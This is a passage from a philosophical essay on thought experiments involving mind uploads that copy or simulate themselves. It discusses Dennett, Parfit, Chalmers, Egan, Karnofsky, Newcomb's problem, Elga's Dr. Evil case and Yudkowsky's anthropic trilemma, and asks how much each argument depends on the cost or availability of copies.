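There are four main kinds of objection to self-simulating uploads: that running a copy takes too many resources or happens too early, that the author has left out something important, that the idea of an upload simulating itself is incoherent, and that the imagined uploads are too different from real ones.

The objection that the first uploads couldn't afford a copy is fair only against a prediction about real uploads. Hanson made such a prediction in 1994, when he argued that uploads would be productive workers, that investors would therefore pay to create them, and that a sharp transition would begin as soon as this investment started. Citing prices is a fair reply to him because his argument is about prices.

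Facts about resources and scale can sometimes matter even to a pure puzzle. The LessWrong post *Consciousness of simulations and uploads* asks readers to imagine someone simulating a woman called Simone, atom by atom, with pencil and paper. Its author couldn't believe that marks on paper would be conscious. A commenter replied by imagining the process sped up until we could talk to Simone. The person doing the writing would live through billions of years for every simulated nanosecond, and we would see only torrents of paper splitting and joining too fast to follow. The commenter accepts that this person has enough time and pencils. He objects that readers picture one person at a desk, and that their disbelief may come from that picture. When an argument relies on a gut reaction, it is fair to object that readers are reacting to the wrong scene.

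A reader may also complain that the case is underspecified. In the invented puzzle, the copy spends a year in the job, but we don't know who runs it, how fast, or with what inputs. If it runs at ordinary speed, the job offer will have lapsed before the report arrives. If the operator simulates the colleagues, the copy may have been miserable because they were badly simulated. If he chooses which reports to pass on, he may have run five copies and shown the upload only the report from the unhappiest. Any of these details could change how much of the report she should believe. Such questions are nearly always fair, but a reader who asks about a detail that makes no difference, such as the colour of the office carpet, is stalling. Readers can avoid this by saying how the answer would affect the conclusion.

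The most damaging objection is that the assumption is incoherent, because an author who can stipulate that computers are free still can't make a contradiction possible. Suppose a thought experiment begins with an upload who always hears a correct forecast of her next choice and always does the opposite. As the previous section showed, no such forecast exists, however fast the computer. A reader who points this out isn't fighting the hypothetical, because the thought experiment doesn't describe a possible situation.

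This objection requires a proof that the assumption is incoherent, because people often call something incoherent when it is only odd. Wolpert showed, for example, that it is logically possible for a computer to simulate itself if the result may arrive late. The objector should also look for a way to repair the hypothetical. One commenter on TimS's post says that he usually strengthens a flawed hypothetical himself and carries on, and that the flaw sometimes turns out not to affect the original point. If the forecast is needed only so that a friend can check it afterwards, it can be kept from the upload in a sealed envelope. No repair is possible if the argument depends on her hearing the forecast and defying it.

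Finally, a reader can accept everything in the case and deny that it applies to real uploads. We can believe Hanson's account of calm, short-lived "spurs" and still expect Ada's copy to be terrified, because no market has selected her for calmness. This is one of the two replies that Alexander explicitly allows, so it doesn't count as fighting the hypothetical. Similarly, a complaint about the price of a copy is fair only if the price makes real uploads differ from the imagined ones in a way that affects the conclusion.

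### Four questions to ask

The following test combines these arguments and is not an established method. It consists of four questions about any thought experiment in which an upload runs copies of itself.

If the ability that a thought experiment assumes is incoherent, the argument fails in its present form, and there is no need to discuss hardware. It helps to check exactly which ability the text describes, because "she runs a copy" and "she learns what she will choose" have very different requirements.

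We can test whether the conclusion depends on the copy by replacing it with something ordinary, such as a twin or a stranger who has done the job. If the argument works just as well, an objection to copying is beside the point, and the author could have left the upload out. The invented puzzle does need a copy, because it is about whether a copy's report is better than a twin's. But she doesn't need to be able to make copies whenever she likes. A single copy that a technician started for his own reasons would be enough. Authors often grant an unlimited power when the argument needs only one use of it, which invites objections they could have avoided.

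*Is the conclusion about the imagined case or about real early uploads?* The costs and laws of the first years matter only if it is about real early uploads. Many arguments are instead about what a person is or how anyone should reason, and these apply to us if they apply at all. For them, the worries of Gendler and Dancy are more relevant than hardware costs.

*Does the argument work with two copies instead of a trillion?* Suppose an author argues that Ada should suspect she is a copy in a trial run. If there are *n* copies whose experiences are indistinguishable from the original Ada's, and she thinks she is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1 instances (a step philosophers dispute), then her chance of being a copy is *n*/(*n* + 1). With two copies, that is already two in three. If the argument only requires her to think she is more likely than not a copy, the rest of the trillion are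 unnecessary and give readers a reason to object. If it requires 99.9%, 999 copies are enough, which would cost a real early upload tens of millions of dollars an hour.

Other arguments fail when the number is smaller. Some commenters on TimS's post discuss a choice between fifty years of torture for one person and a dust speck in the eye of each of an unimaginably large number of people. Anyone who accepts that small harms add up must prefer the torture once the number is large enough. An author might similarly claim that a trillion copies with mild headaches are worse off than one copy in agony, but nobody would agree if only two copies had headaches. This shows the reader that the argument depends on adding up harms across instances, and the reader can ask whether that is legitimate without discussing data centres.

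These are the results for the three claims in the invented exchange.

| Claim | Coherent? | Needs a copy? | About real early uploads? | Would two copies do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upload should treat her copy's report like a memory | Yes | Yes, once | No | Yes |
| The first uploads will use copies to make better decisions than we do | Yes | Yes, routinely | Yes | No |
| They will know what they are going to decide before they decide it | Not for every upload | Yes | Yes | No, and a trillion wouldn't either |

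The man's comment about price is a successful objection to the claim in the middle row but not to the one in the top row. It also makes the bottom claim less likely for the uploads who could have such forecasts. He would have a better objection to that claim if he mentioned the upload who does the opposite of whatever she hears, because that objection would still hold if computers were free.

The test is harder to apply when an author hasn't decided which question to ask. The woman began with a puzzle about evidence and was making forecasts two replies later, and she may not have noticed the change. Leong suggests that people ask how a hypothetical's author plans to connect it to reality, instead of calling it unrealistic. If the man had asked that at the start, she might have said she didn't plan to, and he could have decided whether the puzzle interested him.

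## Thought experiments about consciousness and identity

The puzzle about the miserable year needed only one copy, and it didn't matter who started it. Most well-known thought experiments about consciousness and personal identity need no more than that, and some don't involve a second mind at all.

### Two claimants to one life

In *Where Am I?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978) imagines that surgeons in Houston put his brain in a vat and link it to his body by radio, so that the body can retrieve a warhead from a tunnel where the radiation harms only brains. The links fail underground and he loses the body. Almost a year later he wakes in a new one, visits his brain, and switches off its transmitter on a whim. Nothing happens, because a computer program called Hubert is controlling the body.

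Before the first operation, the technicians build Hubert, a program that duplicates Dennett's brain. They send the body's signals to both and compare the outputs, which remain identical for weeks. Dennett can then flip a master switch between brain and program in mid-sentence and notice only the click. He carries the switch with him, and when he flips it during a lecture, the other mind starts speaking. The two minds had diverged two weeks earlier, and one of them has spent that time trapped in a body that the other controlled.

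The story requires only one duplicate, Hubert, which runs at exactly the speed of a brain. The laboratory makes Hubert without telling the protagonist. The switch he later receives only determines whether his brain or Hubert controls his body. He can't use it to ask Hubert anything, and Hubert never runs ahead of him, so he can't learn how a decision will turn out.

Two instances of an upload would be easier to keep synchronized than a program and a noisy living brain. Engineers already run pairs of computers in lockstep where a fault would be dangerous, and a second Ada would only double the hardware bill. An operator could put Ada in Dennett's position even if she couldn't copy herself, and she might not find out until the other Ada gained control of the voice they shared.

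In the branch-line case, from *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagines entering a machine that records the state of every cell in his body and sends the record to Mars, where another machine builds a replica out of new matter. Older machines destroyed the traveller's body as they scanned it, but this one leaves Parfit alive on Earth, and he can talk to the replica. He then learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and he will die within days. The replica promises to look after his family and finish his book.

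Parfit imagines being copied and then dying a few days later, while his replica lives on. He thinks he should regard this as about as good as ordinary survival, because somebody with his memories, character and plans will carry on. He compares the days after the copying, which the replica won't remember, with the last half-hour before sleep, which some sleeping pills erase from memory.

The branch-line case again needs one copy, made by whoever runs the machine. The original and the copy don't have to be alive at the same time, because Parfit's position is disturbing for a different reason: he goes on living after the machine has made its record. An operator with room for only one instance could save Ada's state on Monday, let her run until Friday, then shut her down and start the copy from Monday's file. Ada couldn't talk to her replica, as Parfit does, but otherwise her situation would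 be the same as his.

Chalmers applies this reasoning to uploading. A scanner copies Dave without harming him, leaving two people, BioDave and DigiDave. We would naturally say that Dave survives as BioDave, who keeps his friends and possessions. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the original brain exists, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could turn him into Dave. This suggests that destructive uploading kills people.

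Someone could reply that a person survives as whichever later being continues him most closely, so Dave would survive as DigiDave once BioDave was gone. Chalmers thinks an optimist does better to treat the case as *fission*, like Parfit's divided brain, and say that Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave.

If the first scans destroy the brain, no early upload will ever meet its BioDave. The argument survives, since it only asks what we should say if the brain had remained. An operator could even make the case cleaner by starting two instances of Ada from one saved state. BioDave can point out that he still has the original brain, but neither Ada has any such advantage over the other. A theory that picks the closest continuation has nothing to pick, and fission looks more natural. (Wolpert's view that it is meaningless to ask which person in a self-simulation is the real one is easier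 to accept here too.)

In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) compares uploading to sending a fax. The machine sends instructions for marking another sheet, and the original sheet stays where it was. Goldwater argues that a mind could survive uploading only if it were abstract, like a novel, whose copies are all equally genuine. The leading theories of personal identity instead treat each person as one particular thing, like a painting. He therefore rejects Chalmers's defence of uploading, which doesn't treat minds as abstract.

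Goldwater's argument requires only that a second copy be possible. A novel with one surviving printed copy is still a novel, and Ada would still be copyable even if nobody could afford to copy her. The comparison with a novel is less helpful once the copies are running, because two Adas would soon have different memories, while copies of a novel keep the same words.

Philosophers are divided on whether someone who goes through a teleporter that uses new matter survives. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Easy copying would be unlikely to settle the question, since everyone who stepped out of the machine would claim to have survived.

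### Rebuilding a mind while it runs

Chalmers's main case for uploading relies on gradual replacement rather than copying. Each month, technicians replace 1% of Dave's brain with circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did, and after 100 months none of the biological brain remains. It would be strange to say that Dave died in any particular month, and if someone insists that he did, the technicians can replace one neuron at a time instead. Chalmers is reasonably confident that Dave survives.

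Chalmers uses the same procedure to argue that Dave stays conscious. The new parts respond to their neighbours just as the old ones did, so Dave behaves as he always has. His consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain. If it vanished when the technicians replaced one part, they could go back and replace that part in ten smaller steps. It would then either fade over several steps or vanish at one, and they could divide that step again. If it never faded, replacing a single neuron, or something smaller, would have to end it, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely.

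If Dave's consciousness fades instead, then at some stage he might see only in black and white while sincerely describing a tomato as red. He would function normally but be completely wrong about his own experience. Chalmers finds this hard to believe too, and concludes that consciousness most probably remains throughout. This is called the *fading qualia* argument, where "qualia" means the felt qualities of experience.

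The *dancing qualia* argument, from Chalmers's earlier book *The Conscious Mind*, is meant to show that the experiences also stay the same in kind. Suppose that a silicon Dave would see blue where the biological Dave sees red. Then two stages of the replacement must differ by a fairly small part of the brain but noticeably in experience. The technicians build both versions of that part and connect them to a switch. As they flip it, Dave's experience of a tomato changes from red to blue and back, but he can't notice, because both versions send the same signals to the rest of his brain. Chalmers thinks this is too strange to accept. The device is much like Dennett's master switch, but it switches only part of a brain.

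Neither argument requires a complete copy, and Dave doesn't need to control the procedure. The price of running a second upload is irrelevant. Accuracy does matter, because Chalmers assumes that the replacements match the originals perfectly. The first uploads may have the wrong rules for how synapses change over weeks, and we can't tell from his argument whether a mind built on slightly wrong rules is conscious.

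Some people doubt the conclusion even for perfect replacements. The philosopher John Searle expected experience to disappear gradually as silicon replaced neurons. In *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, Özkural (2014) thinks an upload would probably have experiences organised much like ours, but that they might feel different because the physical material is different. If the brain's chemistry is part of experience, circuits that reproduce only the electrical signals would leave out some of that experience.

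In *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994), a man called Paul Durham experiments on an upload of himself, which the novel calls a Copy. The Copy runs seventeen times slower than a brain, and according to *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000), even the richest Copies in the book can run no faster. The biological Durham controls the run, and he has disabled the Copy's way out and cut its link to the outside world.

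Durham's earlier Copies all shut themselves down within fifteen minutes of their own time, or four and a quarter hours of his. He reran them hundreds of times in altered surroundings, hoping to find something that would make them stay. Three hundred runs would take a single machine less than eight weeks. These were ordinary trial runs, and Durham could learn from them because he wanted to know what the Copies would do.

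The later experiments concern what the Copy feels. In one, the computer jumps to the Copy's state ten seconds ahead and then works backwards through the states in between. In another, it calculates five stretches of the Copy's time in the order D, B, C, E, A. The Copy notices nothing unusual and decides that the order of the calculation makes no difference to experience, and that perhaps cause and effect don't either. This leads to the "dust theory", which holds that events scattered across the universe could make up a mind if they fitted the right pattern.

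*Dust*, a web page that criticises the theory, objects that a computer can't reach the final state, with its memories of the ten seconds, without first calculating those seconds. It adds that a rule for picking the right pattern out of scattered events would have to contain all the information in the mind, so the dust would contribute nothing. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to his readers, Egan agrees that the jump would almost certainly be impossible, and says he included it because it was the simplest way to dramatise the idea. He doesn't take the dust theory very seriously either, because our universe is far more orderly than it would need to be if any suitable pattern were enough.

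An operator could run the Copy once in the normal order, save its state at the start of each stretch, and then recalculate the stretches in any order. But the Copy would already have lived through the ten seconds normally, and its report at the end would be the same whether or not it experienced anything during the second pass. Egan concedes that Durham's experiments prove nothing, since the Copy's starting state fixes its final state however the computer calculates it. Durham would have the same problem with a faster machine, or if the Copy were in charge.

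The 2010 LessWrong post about Simone first imagines simulating her on an arbitrarily powerful computer. When asked whether she is conscious, she says yes. The post finds her answer believable until it considers the same calculation done with pencil and paper. One second of brain activity takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations by the earlier estimate. At ten seconds per operation, calculating one second of Simone's life by hand would take more than four trillion years, or about 300 times the age of the universe. Simulating her atom by atom would take far longer.

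But the argument is only that if the calculation is conscious on a computer, it must also be conscious on paper. It doesn't include any claim about what early uploads could do. It requires only one Simone, and someone else does the arithmetic, which she has no control over. The author later admitted that the post might be little more than an argument from incredulity.

### Asking a copy whether it is conscious

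Uploads could carry out some of these experiments, which might seem better than only imagining them. Suppose a technician starts a copy of Ada in which new code replaces part of her visual cortex, and Ada asks the copy whether it is conscious. Running the copy for a minute would cost about $70 to $270 at the prices given earlier, so even one of the first uploads might find someone to pay for it.

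The copy says yes. *Consciousness will slip through our fingers* (Dynomight, 2024) explains why Ada learns so little from this answer. If you scan someone's brain, simulate the physics of every neuron and ask the simulation how it feels, it will say what that person would have said, because it follows the same physical rules. None of those rules refers to experience. Likewise, the copy's program and Ada's question determine its answer, and no step in the program checks whether anybody is feeling anything.

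We can put this in terms of probability. Let C be the claim that the copy is conscious. After Ada hears "yes", the odds on C are

P(C | yes) / P(not C | yes) = [P(yes | C) / P(yes | not C)] × [P(C) / P(not C)].

If the program makes the copy say yes whether or not it is conscious, then P(yes | C) and P(yes | not C) are both 1. Their ratio is also 1, so the odds that the copy is conscious don't change. If Ada thought the copy was 60% likely to be conscious before she asked, she should still think so afterwards. A "no" might be just as uninformative, since a technician could alter the copy's speech without changing anything else.

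Ada usually won't know what the program will do, so she can still learn something from the copy's answer. If the copy says that everything has turned grey, the new code has damaged something that talk about colour depends on. If it answers with nonsense, the damage is worse. Like Durham's reruns, these results show how the copy works. They would help Ada decide whether the copy is conscious only if she already knew which workings go with consciousness.

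Actually carrying out the fading qualia procedure would have the same weakness. The technicians would know before they began that Dave's reports would stay the same, because they had chosen parts that guaranteed it. Chalmers's argument rests on how odd it would be for Dave to be so wrong about himself, and we can judge that without replacing any neurons. Chalmers also predicts that people will stop doubting once friends and relatives have had part of their brains replaced and are behaving normally. He may well be right, but those friends and relatives would behave normally whether or not their consciousness had faded.

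Özkural reports an argument by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky that a faithful simulation will claim to be conscious, and that we have no reason to think it is lying. But a copy without experience could make the same claim without lying, because it would have no way to detect what was missing.

Even if someone knew how to merge memories, Ada couldn't find out whether her copy was conscious by taking over its memories. Her own brain model would produce the recollection, so she would remember the copy's evening as vividly as her own, even if nobody had experienced it at the time. Özkural similarly argues that an upload will say nothing has changed, but it can't remember how being biological felt because it recalls its earlier life with its new hardware.

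Farnell quotes a passage from *Permutation City* in which a Copy reflects that no human could have absolute proof of its sentience, though the truth is self-evident to the Copy itself. If Ada is conscious, she can reason from her own case that an exact copy on the same kind of chip probably is too, much as we reason about other people. This reasoning relies on the similarity between them, so it weakens as the technician alters the copy more. She could make the same inference even if the copy never spoke.

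### Explaining the answer

A better experiment would look for what caused the answer, regardless of whether it is true. Chalmers calls the question of why we say we are conscious the "meta-problem" of consciousness. Dynomight points out that this is a question about behaviour, so ordinary science should in principle be able to answer it.

Uploads would make excellent subjects for experiments on consciousness because, unlike biological brains, they could be returned to exactly the same state. A technician could save the state of an upload, Ada, ask her whether she is conscious, and record every signal between the question and her "yes". He could then restart her from the saved state with the same random numbers, block one group of simulated neurons, and see whether her answer changes. A thousand one-minute runs would cost $70,000 to $270,000.

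Suppose he finds that Ada's brain keeps a simplified model of its own activity. The model leaves out the millions of signals involved in seeing red and represents the result as a single inner quality. That would explain why Ada is so sure that she has experiences and finds them so hard to describe in physical terms. The finding could also count against theories that identify consciousness with a process that has no influence on what people say about consciousness, because if such a theory were true, their reports would be accurate only by luck.

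Dynomight finds the subject very confusing for a related reason. If consciousness has no effect on behaviour, evolution could not have acted on it and should not have led us to talk about it, yet we do. A full explanation of why we talk about it might clear this up. Some philosophers would go further and say that explaining why people believe in an inner quality would leave us no reason to think it exists.

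Others would answer that a toothache hurts just as much after the explanation as before. The technician would have explained why Ada says that it hurts, but not why the process in her brain feels like anything, or whether it feels the same on a chip as in living tissue. Ada's biological original also learned to call herself conscious as a child, and the scan copied that habit. When the technician traces Ada's "yes", he may mostly be learning about the original woman's brain.

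The technician needs saved states, many short runs and a good understanding of the recordings. Ada only has to answer the question, so the experiment works even if she can't run copies. In the first years, understanding the recordings would probably be harder than getting the computer time.

### A cheaper copy that gives the same answers

Anyone who pays for a copy will want a more efficient program. The program described earlier skips a synapse until a spike arrives, and few people would expect that to affect experience. A bolder programmer could replace a cluster of thousands of neurons with a much smaller network trained to produce the same outputs. For a short trial, he could also delete whatever the copy won't use, such as childhood memories that nobody will ask about. If the copy only has to answer one question, he could replace the whole copy with a recording of Ada saying yes.

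Hardly anyone would call the recording conscious, but the answer is the same at every stage. The operator may have removed the experience at some stage while keeping the report, and he can't find out which stage by asking. Ada might not even know that he had changed the program.

He can't use the fading qualia argument to decide where to stop. Chalmers's replacement parts preserve the brain's organisation piece by piece, but the small network only has to match the old cluster's inputs and outputs. We could apply the argument to larger and larger clusters, and say that anything that behaves like Ada in every possible situation has her experiences. The recording wouldn't qualify, because it couldn't answer a second question as she would.

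But this makes the copy's experience tonight depend on how it would have answered questions that nobody asks. Deleting an unused memory of a childhood holiday changes some of those answers, but it is hard to believe that it changes how the evening feels to the copy. If it doesn't, the operator can delete another memory, and then another, and we again have to ask where he should stop.

A technician who traced the causes would at least detect the substitution, because the cheaper copy would reach its "yes" by a different route. He would then need a theory of consciousness to decide whether the difference mattered. The operator has a financial reason to think that it does, since he would owe much less to a copy that felt nothing. Comparing the two copies' behaviour wouldn't settle the question. Dennett remarks that even weeks of identical outputs didn't prove that his technicians had copied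 the brain's functional structure, and an operator who tests a cheaper Ada for one evening has much less evidence than that.

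## Thought experiments about choice, probability and reflection

A copy's answers can't show whether it is conscious, but they could help Ada decide whether to take up meditation or accept the job. Copies matter more in thought experiments about practical questions, and in a few of these it matters that the upload can run the copies herself.

### Trying out a life

Karnofsky makes the most ambitious proposal. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he argues that social science advances slowly because clean experiments on people are hard to run. To study meditation, for example, researchers can compare people who meditate with people who don't, but the two groups differ in many other ways, and a randomised trial needs a lot of volunteers. An upload could instead compare copies of herself who do and don't meditate. He also suggests having copies try different cities or schools, or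 setting hundreds of copies to work on one problem by different methods and keeping the most successful. Experimenters could also pay New Yorkers to make copies who move to Chicago. Any copy who wished it had stayed could replace itself with another copy of the New York version.

He is right that these comparisons would be unusually clean. Researchers need about 16(*σ*/*d*)² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. Here *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ for unrelated reasons. Suppose a job lowers happiness by half a point on a ten-point scale. If *σ* is two points, as it might be for strangers, each group needs about 256 people. Copies of Ada start out identical, so *σ* might be only half a point, and each group would need only about 16.

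But 32 copies of Ada are a sample of one person, so they would show what the job does to Ada and reveal very little about what it would do to her sister. Karnofsky says that large numbers of people could learn from the results even if only a few experimented, but this is true only if the people who experiment are similar to those who don't.

What Ada can learn also depends on how many copies she runs. Suppose she starts by treating every probability that the job will make her miserable, from 0 to 100%, as equally plausible. If she runs one copy and it reports a miserable year, her estimate should rise from 50% to 67%. If she runs 100 and 70 report a miserable year, it should be about 70%, give or take nine points. She could also ask what the 30 happy copies had in common. Perhaps most of them made a friend in the first month, which she could try to do too.

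Running more copies reduces only the errors due to chance. If the simulated manager is kinder than the real one, all hundred copies will be too cheerful, and Ada will have spent $3.5 billion to $14 billion, at the prices given earlier, on a precise estimate of how she would feel working for the simulated manager rather than the real one.

Picking the best of many copies is also risky because the best result may be due to luck. Suppose a hundred copies of Ada each try a different city and rate their year there out of ten. Even if every city suits Ada equally well, chance might give the ratings a standard deviation of one point, and the highest would then be about two and a half points above average. Ada would move to a city that suits her no better than the others, unless she first sent a few more copies there to check. Luck doesn't matter in the same way if the copies are looking for a proof,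 because a proof is valid however lucky the copy was to find it.

Copies who know they are in a trial may also behave unnaturally. This matters most for another of Karnofsky's ideas, in which copies hear the same argument from speakers of different apparent race or gender, so that the upload can discover her own prejudices. If Ada wants to find out whether she takes women less seriously, her copy wakes up remembering the purpose of the test, listens to the woman with unusual care, and reports no prejudice, as would a hundred other copies. The operator could start the copies from a state saved last month, before Ada thought of the test. Those copies would listen naturally, but they would not have agreed to take part.

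Karnofsky says he is assuming that uploads can be easily copied and run at different speeds. But he also describes how such uploads could change the world, so the objections about price and permission apply to his argument, at least for the first years. He thinks those years could irreversibly determine whether a world of uploads turns out well. He hopes better social science would help people build a good one, but that science would depend on trial runs, which would be scarcest at the start. Part of his proposal would still work if uploads couldn't run copies at will. A research institute could pay for a few dozen runs and publish the results, and the uploads would only have to volunteer.

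### Playing against a copy

Karnofsky also suggests that an upload could estimate whether a copy will cooperate by examining her own state of mind, because the copy will start with the same one. Similar reasoning appears in the prisoner's dilemma, a well-known puzzle about rational choice. Suppose the operator puts Ada and her copy in separate rooms and offers each of them $1,000. He will also give each of them $1 million if the *other* one turns down her $1,000.

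| | Copy leaves the thousand | Copy takes the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada leaves the thousand** | Both get $1,000,000 | Ada gets nothing, copy gets $1,001,000 |
| **Ada takes the thousand** | Ada gets $1,001,000, copy gets nothing | Both get $1,000 |

Whatever the copy does, Ada gets $1,000 more by taking the money. But if they think alike, they will probably both take it or both leave it, and they do far better if both leave it. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* applies the second argument to a game against an atom-by-atom replica, and concludes that the only real possibilities are those in which both players make the same choice. It concedes that sympathy may influence our reaction, since it is harder to be selfish towards somebody who is literally you. The dilemma disappears if Ada and her copy both want the money for malaria research, so the thought experiment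 must assume that each wants it for herself.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Ada can see a thousand dollars in an open box. A closed box contains either a million dollars or nothing, and she may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor put the million in only if he predicted that she would leave the thousand. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) argues that the two puzzles are the same problem. The predictor's best way to find out what Ada will do is to put a replica of her in a replica of her situation and watch. She then gets her million if and only if the replica leaves its thousand, which is the rule the operator used in the two rooms. Lewis thought it rational to take the thousand in both cases.

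José Luis Bermúdez objected that if Ada is sure her copy will do whatever she does, she no longer believes all four outcomes in the table are possible, so from her point of view she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Céspedes (2013) defends Lewis in *There are replicas and replicas*. The objection is weaker for a realistic copy, because all four outcomes remain possible if the copy will sometimes choose differently from Ada.

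If Ada treats her own choice as evidence about the copy's, leaving the thousand can be better even when the copy is a poor match for her. If the copy does the same as Ada with probability *m*, leaving the thousand is worth *m* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking it is worth (1 − *m*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Leaving it is therefore better whenever *m* is above 50.05%. Other payoffs can require a closer match. If each player gets $3 when both cooperate and $1 when both defect, and a lone defector gets $5 while the other gets nothing, cooperating is better only when *m* is above about 71%.

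So neither puzzle depends on copying. Ada's sister could easily guess right more than 50.05% of the time, and Newcomb's problem divides people in the same way when the sister is the predictor. A copy makes the prediction easier to believe, but one copy is enough. It doesn't have to run at the same time as Ada, because Lewis allows the predictive process to happen before, during or after the choice.

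In both puzzles, somebody else must run the copy or have already run it. Suppose that Ada can look at the predictor's simulation before she chooses. If the copy saw nothing in advance and took only the closed box, Ada knows that the million is in that box, and she can take both boxes and get $1,001,000. The predictor correctly predicted what Ada would do without seeing the simulation, but she has now seen it. To predict her choice after she sees it, he would have to show his copies a result too, and he could not then predict a chooser who does the opposite of any forecast she hears.

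Ada could also run a copy of herself as a rehearsal. If the copy took the thousand, she could sign a contract that fined her $2,000 for doing the same. This would help her if the predictor saved her state after she signed. If he had already saved it, the contract would cost her the thousand dollars and couldn't bring her the million. Being able to rehearse therefore changes Newcomb's problem into a different one, about when Ada should commit herself.

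If Ada and her copy could each simulate the other before choosing, they would face the endless regress described earlier. The post *acausal normalcy*, which discusses how two parties might reach an agreement by reasoning about each other, recommends that they write out arguments or formal proofs about each other instead. This takes much less computing and avoids the regress.

### Which instance am I?

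If the predictor's copy of Ada has an evening indistinguishable from hers, Ada can't rule out that she is the copy. If she is, her choice determines what goes into the original Ada's box. Suppose she cares only about how much money the original Ada gets, and gives probability *q* to being the copy. Leaving the thousand has an expected gain of *q* × $1,000,000 and an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × $1,000, so she should leave it if *q* is above 1 in 1,001. This holds even if she considers only what her own choice will cause. Aaronson answers Newcomb's problem in a similar way. The argument doesn't apply if Ada wants the money for whichever instance she happens to be.

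In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2004) uses a thought experiment to address how large *q* should be. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a battlestation on the moon when the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message. The Force tells him it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and that the duplicate is reading the same message. If the duplicate doesn't surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture it. Elga thinks Dr. Evil should be equally confident that he is the duplicate and that he is Dr. Evil, and should therefore surrender.

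Elga supports the even split with a story about a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and toss a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. Let *a* be the probability that Al should give, on waking, to being Al. The coin has no effect on the duplication, so the probability of heads and being Al is 0.1*a*, and the probability of tails and being the duplicate is 0.9(1 − *a*). Now suppose that the researchers wake only one of the two: Al if the coin landed heads, the duplicate if it landed tails. Elga claims that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, and should still give heads a probability of 10%. In that case

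0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)) = 0.1,

which is true only if *a* is one half.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, call this circular. The person who wakes is no longer sure who he is, and knows that his identity depends on the coin. If he starts out 90% confident of being Al, the formula gives heads a probability of 50%, which is consistent. The probability stays at 10% only if he has already split his confidence evenly, as Elga set out to prove he should. Elga replied that the claim about the coin is plausible enough to serve as a premise. He points out in his own paper that if memories of being Al were good evidence, anyone who woke, including the duplicate, would be relieved at having escaped the coma. Azhar and colleagues don't accept the premise, but they think an even split is reasonable when nothing favours either possibility, and they agree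 that Dr. Evil should surrender.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the even split as a rule. He distinguishes risk, where we have good reason to use a particular probability, from uncertainty, where we don't. Tossing a coin with a known bias involves risk, but which of two identical people you are is a matter of uncertainty, and to say "one half" is to claim knowledge that nobody has. He also imagines a woman with infinitely many numbered duplicates. If she thinks each number equally likely to be hers, each must have probability zero, and these zeros don't add up to the certainty that she has some number. This counts against a rule meant to hold everywhere, but no data centre could run infinitely many copies, so for Ada and one copy the objection about uncertainty is the serious one.

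The thought experiment only needs the Force to make a duplicate, but Elga closes by considering what would happen if Dr. Evil could copy himself too. Dr. Evil might have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in his battlestation, all in the same state of mind as him, and arranging to have them tortured if they *did* surrender. With 998 such brains, his chance of being the Force's duplicate falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,000, and he should carry on with his plan. The Force could respond with thousands of duplicates, and he could respond with millions. Elga is uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race". An early upload couldn't compete with her operator in this way, because the operator would control the chips needed to run copies.

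Elga's question can arise without a copy. He compares Dr. Evil with O'Leary, a man locked in the boot of his car who knows that he will wake at one o'clock and again at two, having forgotten the first waking. When O'Leary wakes, he can't tell which time it is. An operator could put Ada in the same position by restarting her twice from the same saved state on one set of chips.

### Winning the lottery by making copies

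Elga applies his rule only to people in the same possible world. If the Force might have made no duplicate, Dr. Evil can't use the rule to work out how likely that is. But many people feel that if one outcome would produce many more instances of you than another, you should expect to find yourself in it. Yudkowsky (2009) examines the consequences of this idea in *The Anthropic Trilemma*.

An upload buys a lottery ticket with a one in a billion chance of winning and has the computer pause her before the draw. If she wins, the computer starts a trillion copies of her, lets them enjoy the news for ten seconds, then merges them into one and carries on. If she loses, it wakes her as a single copy. Suppose she weights each outcome by its probability times the number of copies that wake up. Winning then has a weight of one in a billion times a trillion, which is 1,000, and losing has a weight of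 about 1. By this count, she should be 99.9% sure that she will wake to find that she has won.

Nobody needs a trillion copies to see the problem. Give Ada a 1 in 10 chance of winning, with 90 instances if she wins and one if she loses. In ten such lotteries she would win about once, making 90 winning instances, and lose nine times, making nine losing ones. Of the 99 instances, 90 are winners, or

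(0.1 × 90) / (0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 1) = 9/9.9 ≈ 91%.

Even two instances would raise her chance from 10% to 18%, which is too much, since copying can't change which number comes out of the machine.

The small version might be affordable. The argument doesn't seem to require the winners to be awake at the same time, so the operator could run them one after another from the same saved state. Ninety runs of ten seconds take three minutes at a speed factor of 5 and cost $1,000 to $4,000. A trillion runs would occupy the same machine for about 63,000 years. Merging the winners is also much easier than merging copies who had led separate lives. If the instances have stayed identical, the computer only has to compare their files and keep one.

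Yudkowsky sees several ways out and dislikes all of them. One is to accept that Ada can steer her own future experience towards winning, without anyone else ever being able to detect it. Another, which Nick Bostrom suggested to him, is that she should expect to be a winner after five seconds and a loser after fifteen, when the copies have merged. In the small version, her chance of being a winner would be 91% after five seconds and 10% after fifteen. But somebody who has won after five seconds will still have won after fifteen, so by the ordinary rules of probability the later figure should be 1 × 0.91 + 0 × 0.09, or 91%.

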